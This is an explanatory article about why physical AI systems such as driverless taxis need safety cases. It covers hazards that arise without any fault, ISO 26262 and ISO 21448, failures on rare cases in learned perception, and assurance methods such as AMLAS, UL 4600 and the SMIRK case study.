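# Why physical AI systems need their own safety case: perception, actuation and the accountability gap

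## What a safety case is, and what makes an AI system physical

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that run oil platforms and nuclear plants have written safety cases for decades, and makers of driverless cars now write them too. A physical AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings with learned software and acts on them through actuators. Learned software gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. An actuator, such as a brake, a steering motor or a robot's elbow joint, turns a command into force or motion. Some engineers and safety researchers hold that such a machine needs its own safety case, in addition to whatever its maker can show about the AI model inside it or the wiring around it, while others would rely on other safeguards.

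### Hazard, risk and safety case

Safety engineers give a few everyday words narrow meanings. Harm is injury to people. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car rolling downhill without brake pressure. The same hazard hurts nobody on an empty test track. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so engineers may work harder to prevent a rare fatal event than a weekly scratch. A system is safe if its remaining risk is low enough to accept, and someone has to argue that the risk is that low.

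A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), takes its definition from British defence standard 00-056, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" supported by a body of evidence. Under the ministry's guidance, a project must show that every risk it has identified is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This British legal formula means that the owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The evidence can include test results, calculations, operating history and expert judgement. Work on the case starts while the system is still a concept and continues throughout its time in service.

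British nuclear engineers were already writing safety cases in the late 1950s, as narratives about a design and the reasons for it. About twenty years later, Britain considered an American type of reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to spell out the argument that connected the evidence to each safety goal.

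The safety case method spread to the offshore oil industry after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The government told Parliament that the main one was for the operator to keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would review continuously (Hansard, 1990). According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 put some of Cullen's principal recommendations into law. The company that created the risk therefore had to argue that its operations were safe, and could no longer leave that to an inspector with a checklist.

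Early safety cases ran to many pages of prose, and reviewers had to find the argument themselves. In the 1990s researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation, which draws the argument as a tree of labelled boxes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes two ways to build a tree. One starts with the top claim and splits it until evidence can support each part. The other starts with the evidence and works upwards. A very small tree for an invented driverless taxi might read as follows.

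- Claim: the taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in the city centre, by day and night, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or light rain.
  - Sub-claim: no single fault in the brakes, steering or computers leaves the taxi out of control. Evidence: an analysis of how each part can fail, and track tests in which engineers disconnect parts while the taxi is moving.
  - Sub-claim: the taxi detects people in its path early enough to stop. Evidence: night tests with dummies, and recorded drives in which human reviewers marked every pedestrian. Assumption: the dummies and recordings resemble the people who walk in this city centre.
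  - Sub-claim: the taxi does not drive outside the city centre or in heavy rain. Evidence: tests of the map boundary and the rain sensor. Assumption: the map is current.

A reviewer can challenge any part of this tree. The three sub-claims may all be true without establishing the top claim. For example, a taxi that brakes hard for every shadow satisfies all three, but other cars run into the back of it. An assumption may also fail. If every test dummy wore a light coat, the tests give little reason to trust the taxi near someone dressed in black. Even a good tree does not prove the top claim, since no test programme covers every street scene, and critics of safety cases doubt that reviewers reliably notice flaws in the argument.

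Regulators have nonetheless chosen this method for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which is built around a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft already required the submission of a valid safety case, as the American road safety agency, NHTSA, noted in its request for comments, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The rules cover only road vehicles, so they don't apply to warehouse robots or humanoids.

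How much risk is acceptable depends partly on which comparison the rule-makers choose. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that, under the new regulation, the maker must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds the risk of a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work in comparable situations. A manually driven vehicle may have a tired or distracted driver, so the competent driver could well be the harder standard to meet.

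### Functional safety and the operational design domain

Much of the engineering behind a car's safety case comes from functional safety, the practice of preventing harm caused by faults in hardware and software. For electric power steering, engineers list the ways it could fail dangerously, such as the motor pulling the wheel when nobody has turned it. They rate how bad each failure would be and design against it. For example, two sensors measure the driver's effort, and a small program compares their readings. If the readings disagree, the program cuts power to the motor and the driver steers without assistance. The steering is then in a safe state, meaning that the risk is acceptably low.

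Functional safety is based on the assumption that a system is safe if it does what its designers specified. This suits power steering, where the motor has few inputs and an engineer can specify the right response to each, but it suits city driving much less well because nobody has managed to do the same for everything that can happen in a street. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) points out that ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The paper still treats the standard as necessary. Without a driver to switch off a failing part, the parts have to be more reliable than before. The European Commission's regulation uses a separate term, operational safety, for hazards that occur without any fault, such as when a sensor system is working properly but misses a pedestrian.

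Designers can shrink the problem by limiting where and when the machine works. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which they design it, including roads, weather, speeds, times of day and tasks. Under the European Commission's regulation, authorities can approve driverless vehicles only for a predefined area, for a fixed route between two hubs, or for parking themselves in a designated car park. Burton and colleagues describe the same strategy in urban trials, where companies confined their vehicles to areas for which they had highly detailed maps and test data. Restricting a vehicle in this way also makes it less useful.

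A safety case for a narrow domain has to cover only the conditions inside that domain. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* notes that the argument is incomplete until the maker can show that the vehicle stays inside. It is easy to keep a car within a map boundary but harder to keep it out of fog, which can form in the middle of a journey. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) asks who or what handles a departure from the domain when no driver is on board. The usual answer is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. To do this, the car must detect that conditions have changed, and fog degrades the sensors it needs to detect the fog.

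### From sensor to brake

Researchers often call physical AI "embodied AI". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, covers systems that close a loop of perception, decision and action through physical hardware, from robot arms and humanoids to self-driving vehicles. This definition excludes a conventional factory robot that repeats a programmed path, because it has motors but no learned components. It also excludes a program that recommends drug doses, even if the software is entirely learned, because its output reaches the patient only through a doctor.

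Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street at night when a person in dark clothes steps off the kerb into its path, 40 metres ahead. Burton and colleagues divide what a driving system does into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

Hardware does most of the sensing. Cameras pick up little contrast between a dark coat and dark asphalt. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it works without street lighting. Radar measures distance and speed through rain but returns only a coarse outline. A stored map supplies the positions of kerbs and crossings.

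Understanding turns these signals into a description of the scene: what each object is, where it is and where it is heading. Learned software usually does this work, because nobody knows how to write rules that reliably pick a person out of an array of pixels. Its output is a set of probabilities, which can change abruptly. Burton and colleagues describe a network that rates part of an image as 83% likely to contain a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. The label matters for the steps that follow because a road sign, unlike a person, cannot move.

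Deciding means choosing whether to brake, slow down or steer around the person. Some planning software follows written rules and some is learned. In the last step, acting, a controller converts the chosen deceleration into brake pressure at each wheel, normally with conventional software of the kind that functional safety handles well. Then the cycle repeats, with the car closer to the person and slightly different camera images.

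The learned components of a physical AI system usually sit between sensors and actuators that engineers know how to test. A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It interprets the scene and decides what to do in a single learned step, so an engineer trying to find where the machine mistook a person for a road sign may find no label to inspect.

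Each step feeds the next, so a small early error can end as a large movement. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), which draws on more than 500 works, concludes that safety emerges from the whole loop rather than from any one module. *From bits to atoms* (2026) extends the chain beyond the machine, tracing how faults and attacks can cross from cloud services and data, through the decision software, to the hardware that touches people.

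### What a motor adds

A wrong command to a motor produces force directly, whereas a wrong sentence on a screen can injure someone only after a person or another program acts on it. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 190 kilojoules of kinetic energy, which rises with the square of its speed.

The taxi must also decide in time to stop. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres every second, so it would reach the person in 2.9 seconds. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, takes 13.8 metres, which leaves 1.9 seconds in total for sensing, understanding and deciding. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 24 metres and the margin falls to 1.1 seconds. If the command to brake on the dry road comes half a second too late, the taxi hits the person at about 35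 km/h. A human supervisor in a control room cannot review a decision in that time, though the taxi may still be able to stop if its classification wavers between "person" and "road sign" for a few frames.

A physical system's actions also cannot be undone the way a software change can. An engineer who tests a program that edits a database can run it first on an exact copy of the data, hold each change until a colleague approves it, and restore yesterday's version if the result is wrong. These safeguards are all weaker on the road. A simulator can rehearse the night-time crossing, but it only approximates the pedestrians, headlights and wet asphalt, so a good result is an estimate of what the real car will do. Pausing can itself be dangerous, because a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Restoring the earlier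 state is only partly possible, since a damaged bumper can be repaired but a death is permanent.

Physical and purely digital AI systems differ in degree. A bank transfer or a leaked password can be as hard to reverse as a dent, and an error by a slow robot arm behind a fence may be easier to recover from than either. The difference is greatest where machines move fast or with great force among people who never agreed to take part, as driverless cars do and mobile robots increasingly do.

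### The competing views

Supporters of a separate safety case want the maker to argue, with evidence, that the whole machine is acceptably safe in its stated environment, including from dangers that arise when nothing in it has broken. Advocates of containment would surround the learned component with simpler conventional safeguards and base the safety claim on those. Others would judge the machine by its record, comparing its crashes with those of human drivers in the same kind of driving. A fourth group would train the robot's model to recognise and avoid dangerous actions.

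They disagree on four points:

- what the known accidents show about the causes of harm;
- whether anyone can fairly be blamed when a learned machine injures someone;
- who compensates the injured person in law;
- who should check the safety case.

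## The argument for a separate case: hazards that arise without any fault

A driverless taxi can run someone over while its brakes, sensors and computers all work exactly as specified. Supporters of a separate safety case start from such accidents because functional safety deals with parts that fail. Burton and colleagues, an interdisciplinary team mostly at the University of York, trace the danger to the parts of driving that nobody can write down. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that engineers have defined safety too narrowly for vehicles without drivers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies the way machines learn from data as a further cause.

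### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term semantic gap for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they specify. Suppose a delivery van blocks the taxi's lane and the centre line is solid, so traffic law forbids crossing it. Most human drivers look for oncoming traffic and go round. A taxi that follows the rule stops behind the van, where the next car may hit it. Any driver could explain what the designers intended, but the written rules remain incomplete. If the designers add an exception for parked vans, they need others for fallen branches and for police officers waving traffic through, each with its own conditions about visibility and speed.

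Two of the gap's three causes are the open environment and the complexity of the system itself. A city street contains more combinations of people, vehicles and weather than anyone can list, and it keeps changing as new kinds of vehicle arrive and people learn how to behave around driverless cars. The taxi needs several kinds of sensor to make up for each other's weaknesses, and software to merge their signals and predict what other road users will do. Its designers cannot foresee every way these parts will interact.

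The remaining cause is that people hand decisions over to the machine. A car with a driver can have an incomplete specification, because the driver decides what to do in situations it doesn't cover. Without a driver, the specification has to settle what the car does in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

Machine learning lets engineers give a system examples of good behaviour where they cannot give it rules. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect because the engineers must then show that what the system learned matches what they meant, which may be just as hard as writing the behaviour down.

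The same paper also finds a semantic gap in AI Clinician, a system with no motors. AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 recorded variables to sort each patient into one of 750 states. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the program may recommend more fluid for a patient when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The semantic gap is therefore a reason to demand a safety argument for any learned system whose mistakes can injure people, and can't by itself justify special treatment for physical AI. The difference is that a doctor can refuse AI Clinician's advice, though a busy one may stop questioning it, whereas the taxi's software controls the brakes without anyone reviewing its decisions first.

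### Dangerous without being broken

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard known as ISO 26262, deliberately excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers that subject under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It keeps the older definition of a hazard but changes the source of harm from "malfunctioning" behaviour to "hazardous" behaviour, so the definition also covers a car that is dangerous even when it behaves as designed.

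The new standard's central term is functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. The specification may be incomplete, as when it omits an uncommon road sign, or the technology may be limited, as when a sensor's range is too short. An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without hurting anyone, until a circumstance in the world, called the triggering condition, makes it cause hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

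The taxi and the pedestrian in dark clothes fit the same pattern. The insufficiency is that the camera software is poor at telling dark coats from dark asphalt, and the triggering condition is someone in such a coat on an unlit stretch of road. The hazardous behaviour is that the taxi continues at 50 km/h. A mechanic examining the car afterwards would find nothing to replace, and an identical new car would do the same at the same spot.

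Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Known hazardous scenarios, such as low sun shining into the camera, are fairly easy to work on because engineers can test them, then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because engineers must find them before they can fix them, using long road trials and large numbers of simulated variations. They stop when the remaining risk meets a criterion set beforehand, such as an accident rate per kilometre based on traffic statistics. After release, the maker has to keep watching for scenarios that everyone missed.

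In 2019 Burton and colleagues complained that this approach was still aimed at driver assistance. The 2022 edition partly addresses this by covering every level of automation. Koopman and Widen object that the standard, though it allows for later improvements, still relies on engineers being able to find enough of the unknown hazards before release to make the car acceptably safe. That may be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are very many of them and each is very rare. If a thousand different oddities each turned up once in ten million encounters with pedestrians, together they would turn up once in 10,000 encounters, which is often enough to matter. Finding and fixing one of them would remove a thousandth of the danger.

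### Where the software safety principles give way

Safety engineers had worked out what a convincing argument about software should contain well before cars had learned components. Researchers at York condensed it into the "4+1" principles:

1. Engineers define safety requirements that address how the software could contribute to a hazard.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into smaller ones.
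3. They show that the finished software satisfies the requirements.
4. They find and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the design itself has introduced.

Under the "plus one" principle, engineers should establish confidence in each of the other four in proportion to the risk. Learned components make all five harder to satisfy.

If sensing and deciding take half a second, the taxi's 24-metre stopping distance on a wet road grows to 31 metres, so the perception software must report every person in its path from at least that far away. But this requirement depends on the word "person", which nobody can define in terms of pixels. The National Academies committee raises the same difficulty about cars, noting that it is unclear how to specify that an image contains one. The engineers also have to decide whether "person" covers a child on someone's shoulders or a man inside a mascot costume,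 and the taxi will encounter cases they never discussed.

Suppose they agree on a definition. In conventional software, they would then break the 31-metre requirement down into a sensor range, a processing time and eventually lines of code, and a reviewer could check each step against the one before. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) shows how to do much of this formally. The method starts with the set of safe situations and works backwards through the controller to find which scene descriptions would make it keep the car within that set. The perception software must then produce one of those descriptions whenever the car starts from a safe situation. In the paper's notation, perception(x) must belong to wp(controller)(S) for every x in S, where S is the safe set and wp(controller)(S) is the set of descriptions that lead the controller to a safe result.

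The breakdown of requirements stops at the neural network, because its specification is a set of training examples. Those examples can fail to capture what the designers intended without anyone noticing. A person who labels images may draw the box around a pedestrian badly or leave it out, and the network learns from the mistake. It may also learn something that nobody meant to teach. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Its designers never specified that snow indicates a bear, but their photographs were consistent with that rule.

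The third principle, showing that the software satisfies its requirements, then depends mostly on testing. With ordinary code, an engineer who has tested a speed limiter at 49 and 51 km/h can read the program to see what happens at 50. Nobody can read a large network this way, so a correct answer on one frame does not guarantee a correct answer on the next. Rueß and Burton describe one property that engineers can state exactly. A network is locally resilient at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures how different two images are and ε is a small number. The National Academies committee, whose evidence runs to the end of 2024, found that proofs of this kind covered only narrow classes of change and did not scale to large networks. Even with better proof methods, the property would help little here, because changing a pedestrian's coat alters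 the image far more than a small ε allows.

Under the fourth principle, engineers search for hazards that their design has created. For ordinary software, they have long catalogues of typical mistakes, such as two processes writing to the same memory at once. Learned components can fail in other ways. The National Academies report shows a photograph of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich after researchers changed the image too slightly for the eye to notice. Controllers that learn by trial and error can become unstable. Engineers who suspect a gap in what a network has learned cannot find it by inspecting its millions of parameters.

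ISO 26262 calls for stricter methods where the risk is higher, on the reasonable assumption that more rigour catches more mistakes. With a learned component, however, extra work doesn't increase confidence by a known amount. For example, engineers can keep some strange objects out of the training data and measure how often the system recognises them as unfamiliar. But the result is informative only if those objects resemble the strange objects the car will meet later, and the committee points out that nobody can check this before the car is in use.

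Rueß and Burton distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the learning technique. The trouble with the word "person" comes from the task, so a hand-programmed detector would have the same problem. The opaque parameters and what the model learned from snow come from the technique, so a better technique might remove them.

### Average accuracy and the pedestrian the detector always misses

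A learning algorithm usually adjusts the network to minimize its average error over the training data. If a certain kind of pedestrian appears in one image in 10,000, the network can get all of those images wrong and still score very well. The National Academies committee describes this as trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, as saying that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake means hitting a pedestrian or a worker.

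The committee illustrates the distance between the two fields with two figures. In the National Academies summary, the best image classifier labels 97.0% of the pictures in a standard test correctly, whereas a safety-critical system is commonly expected to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The two are only loosely comparable, because the first counts errors per picture and engineers normally state the second per hour of operation. A car also sees a pedestrian in many frames, so one wrong frame rarely matters. The committee expects the rest of the system, including radar and lidar, to make up for errors in the camera software. Its more important point is about how the errors are distributed, as an example with invented numbers will show.

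Suppose a driverless taxi's detector processes 10 frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the same pedestrian for a whole second is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. An engineer might conclude that the taxi will never overlook anyone for that long.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, because the person wears the same coat in all ten frames. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves a kind of pedestrian that the detector always misses, and that the taxi has 10 encounters an hour. Then:

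- missed people per hour: 10 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻³;
- people hit per hour, if the taxi hits 1 in 100 of those it misses: 10⁻³ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵.

At its strictest level, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The hypothetical taxi's rate is a thousand times higher. The target only gives a sense of scale, because it applies to events such as a chip failing, most of which would not injure anyone, and no standard sets the same figure for missed pedestrians.

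The blind spot barely changes the detector's average score. If all encounters last equally long, it raises the overall share of missed frames from 1% to about 1.01%. Cutting the misses on ordinary pedestrians to 0.1% of frames would lower the probability of ten independent misses from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, but the taxi would still hit people at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed one in 10,000. With one in ten million, the rate would be 10⁻⁸. But to confirm the one in ten million by driving, with 95% confidence, a maker would need about 30 million encounters without missing anyone, which would take three million hours at 10 encounters an hour. Looking for the blind spots directly is more promising. The committee recommends dividing the environment into scenarios and setting an accuracy requirement for each, strictest where mistakes do the most harm. Another sensor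 would also help. If lidar missed only one in a thousand of the people the camera always misses, the invented rate would drop to 10⁻⁸. Either remedy has to appear in an argument about the whole taxi, because the camera software's test score doesn't measure what the lidar can see.

### When no driver can intervene

ISO 26262's method for rating hazards also relies on the driver. Engineers judge how badly a hazard could injure someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure), and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). Together these give a level from A to D, with D the strictest, as *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) explains. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. The table gives a few combinations.

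| Severity and exposure | Easy to control | Normally controllable | Hard or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly fatal, common situation | B | C | D |
| Severe but probably survivable, common situation | A | B | C |
| Possibly fatal, uncommon situation | below A | A | B |

Suppose a fault removes the power assistance from a car's brakes in everyday traffic. If engineers judge that nearly all drivers would press the pedal harder, this possibly fatal hazard is rated B. With nobody in the car to press harder, the same fault moves to the right-hand column and is rated D, unless a second brake system takes over. *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applied the standard to a system that keeps a car in its lane and found the same effect, with some hazards rated differently at different levels of automation.

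This matters because driverless cars often use steering and brakes that engineers designed for ordinary cars. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* describes how a maker can rely on the parts' existing ratings and forget that those ratings assumed a competent driver. Severity and exposure may also change, since a taxi fleet can operate for more hours than private cars, and more of them at night. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid argue that automation undermines human control as a primary way of dealing with hazards.

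Makers can correct the ratings by reassessing them without assuming a driver, which requires only careful use of ISO 26262. But a D rating for the brakes would not have protected the pedestrian in the dark coat, because the brakes would already have worked if the software had applied them.

Drivers also keep cars inside their operational design domain. ISO 21448 sets out who has to step in at each level of automation when the system reaches its limits. At level 2, where the car steers and brakes under supervision, the driver steps in. At level 3, a user who may do other things must be ready to take over, and at level 4 the system itself has to respond. Koopman and Widen compare the driver's traditional role to that of a pilot, who decides not to fly in extreme weather. A level 4 taxi has to refuse the trip itself, and if a sudden downpour begins on the way, it has to start the minimal risk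 manoeuvre.

The software that recognises the limits may also have to use machine learning, in which case it makes mistakes of its own. The National Academies committee suggests teaching a classifier where the domain's boundary lies by training it on conditions just outside, such as slightly too much fog. Engineers then have to choose how sensitive to make the classifier. One that catches nearly every departure also raises false alarms, and a taxi that keeps stopping in its lane because of them creates a hazard for other people.

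The designers at least thought of fog. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. The car may then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or may not classify the worker as a person at all. No boundary detector checks for yellow clothing, because nobody listed it as a limit of the system. A detector for unfamiliar objects might also miss it. The committee explains that networks tend to learn only the features needed for their training task. If colour never mattered in training, an unusual colour may not appear in the network's internal description of the scene.

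### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen conclude that engineers should change the definition of safety. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, engineers reduce the risk from each hazard separately until it is acceptable, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks that remain. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, addresses the total risk.

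Total risk can leave out things that people care about. Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 15 of them pedestrians, that would leave 50 deaths, 30 of them pedestrians. People on foot would have good reason to object. Breaking the law raises a similar problem. One maker programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph and later had to recall them. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider this an unreasonable risk even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

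Koopman and Widen define a system as acceptably safe if it satisfies a set of safety constraints. These will usually include a limit on total risk, and others might protect particular groups or require the car to clear the lane for a fire engine. The safety case has to show that the system meets all of them throughout its life. Koopman and Widen also delete the phrase "in a given environment" from the usual definition of a safety case. A maker could otherwise argue that the car is safe in dry weather and disclaim responsibility for how it behaves in rain.

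The proposal makes it easier to state objections that a single risk figure would hide, but it makes the safety case harder to finish. The constraints come from stakeholders, who may want incompatible things, and the definition has no rule for choosing between them. If the pedestrians in the invented city insist on their constraint, the system stays off the road and 50 people a year die whom it would have saved. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion. Their own example also doesn't require dropping the environment from the definition, since a maker could keep it and add a claim that the car reliably stays inside its domain or copes when it leaves.

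### The objection that this is ordinary requirements engineering

An engineer can accept all of these examples and still see nothing new in them. If the designers forgot about dark coats, they wrote incomplete requirements, which is an old problem in engineering. The remedy would be to write better requirements and test more. Burton and colleagues concede that capturing what people intend is already a general problem with complex systems. ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that one could treat functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, the term for mistakes that engineers build into every copy of a product.

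*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines the error detection and handling mechanisms that ISO 26262 requires and finds that, in general, they can work as well for learned components as for programmed ones. Range checks, for example, reject impossible values regardless of how the software was made. Engineers can also follow the standard's advice to use diverse software by training different kinds of model on different data and comparing the results.

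ISO's reply is that the two standards require different work. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no departure, so engineers have to examine the intended function itself and search for conditions that nobody has listed. Range checks won't reveal these conditions, because a detector that overlooks someone can report an empty road, which is a plausible output. Comparing two models trained on different data may not reveal them either, because both datasets may lack images of the same rare kind of pedestrian.

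Supporters of a separate case disagree about how much existing safety practice still applies. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2023) argue that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) similarly argues that the established disciplines are mature but that probabilistic, data-dependent systems strain their methods. Rueß and Burton go further, arguing that standards such as ISO 26262 do not readily apply to AI systems, and that attempts to make a learned system fit them succeed only for a rather small class of machines.

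The more moderate position is better supported. The first of the 4+1 principles still describes what the taxi's engineers should aim for, even if they can't fully achieve it, and re-rating the brakes without a driver is existing practice. The objection shows that "separate" can mislead, because ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, and a maker could extend that document instead of writing a second one. But as Koopman and Widen point out, the required case argues only for functional safety, so a maker could complete it for the taxi without addressing dark coats, yellow jackets or sudden rain.

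How much the extra argument adds depends on the machine's surroundings. The National Academies committee observes that an industrial robot or a warehouse vehicle, unlike a car, can have a reasonably predictable environment. If a robot behind a fence handles six kinds of box, its engineers may be able to list nearly everything it will encounter, and then careful requirements and conventional tests cover most of the danger. The case for the extra argument is stronger when the robot works outside the fence, among people whose behaviour and clothing its designers do not control.

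## How a safety case for a learned component is built, and the doubts about it

Safety engineers at the University of York have published a method for writing the extra argument that a learned component needs, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer account with a worked example.

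### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers work through the stages as they develop the component and finish each one by filling in a template for a branch of the argument tree. If a test fails, they go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data or reconsider a requirement. Like the 4+1 principles, the method leads from hazards to requirements to tests, but it treats the training data as part of the specification.

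| Stage | Main evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the component's job | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it |
| Requirements | Measurable targets, with expert reviews or simulations of them | A model that meets the targets also meets the assigned requirements |
| Data | A log of how engineers gathered the data, and checks on the result | The data are good enough to train and test the model |
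| Learning | A log of design choices, and the developers' own test results | The developers chose and trained the model suitably |
| Verification | Results on data the developers never used, sometimes with formal proofs | The model meets its targets on unfamiliar inputs |
| Deployment | Tests inside the machine, a log of assumptions and a monitoring plan | The model stays safe enough once installed |

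Paterson and colleagues apply the stages to software that detects stop signs. During scoping, engineers might begin with the number of signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles. From this they work out that the detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. A car that stops for an imaginary sign may be hit from behind, so the detector must also limit false detections to fewer than 1% of frames.

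At the requirements stage, the engineers turn these rules into metrics a machine learning team can compute. The example uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when something hides half the sign.

The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the engineers remove pictures of signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few pictures of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The developers then train many candidate models, choose one with an acceptable balance between missed signs and false detections, and record why they chose it. To verify the model, testers look for difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Finally, the car's computer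 may need a compressed version of the model, which can be less accurate, so the engineers repeat the verification on that computer.

AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Paterson and colleagues say they address conventional networks rather than generative models, so a robot foundation model would need a method that does not yet exist in this form. They also leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

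### From the component to the whole machine

An AMLAS argument rests on the stated assumption that someone has already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. If that wider analysis left out the risk of the taxi stopping on a level crossing, even a flawless safety case for its camera software would not cover it.

The York programme's companion method for the wider analysis is SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. It applies to any such system, including robots.

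Makers and assessors of driverless vehicles can use UL 4600 to check what a safety argument should address. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still current. It added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The extract from its scope on GlobalSpec covers misleading sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulations. It also gives the example of injured people outside a building who call driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. If a vehicle can't handle situations like this, its maker has to exclude them explicitly in the safety case.

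ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues before a full standard is ready. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* explains that ISO/PAS 8800 also deals with confidence in the tools engineers use to develop AI models. Makers may need several of these documents at once. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with a newer ISO document on automated driving, arguing that the older standards are insufficient from level 3 upwards.

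### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published case

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case. An early exception was the case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes at full power if it finds one. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the software, the data and the complete safety argument for this learned component. They believed it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone outside the team that developed the method. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real car.

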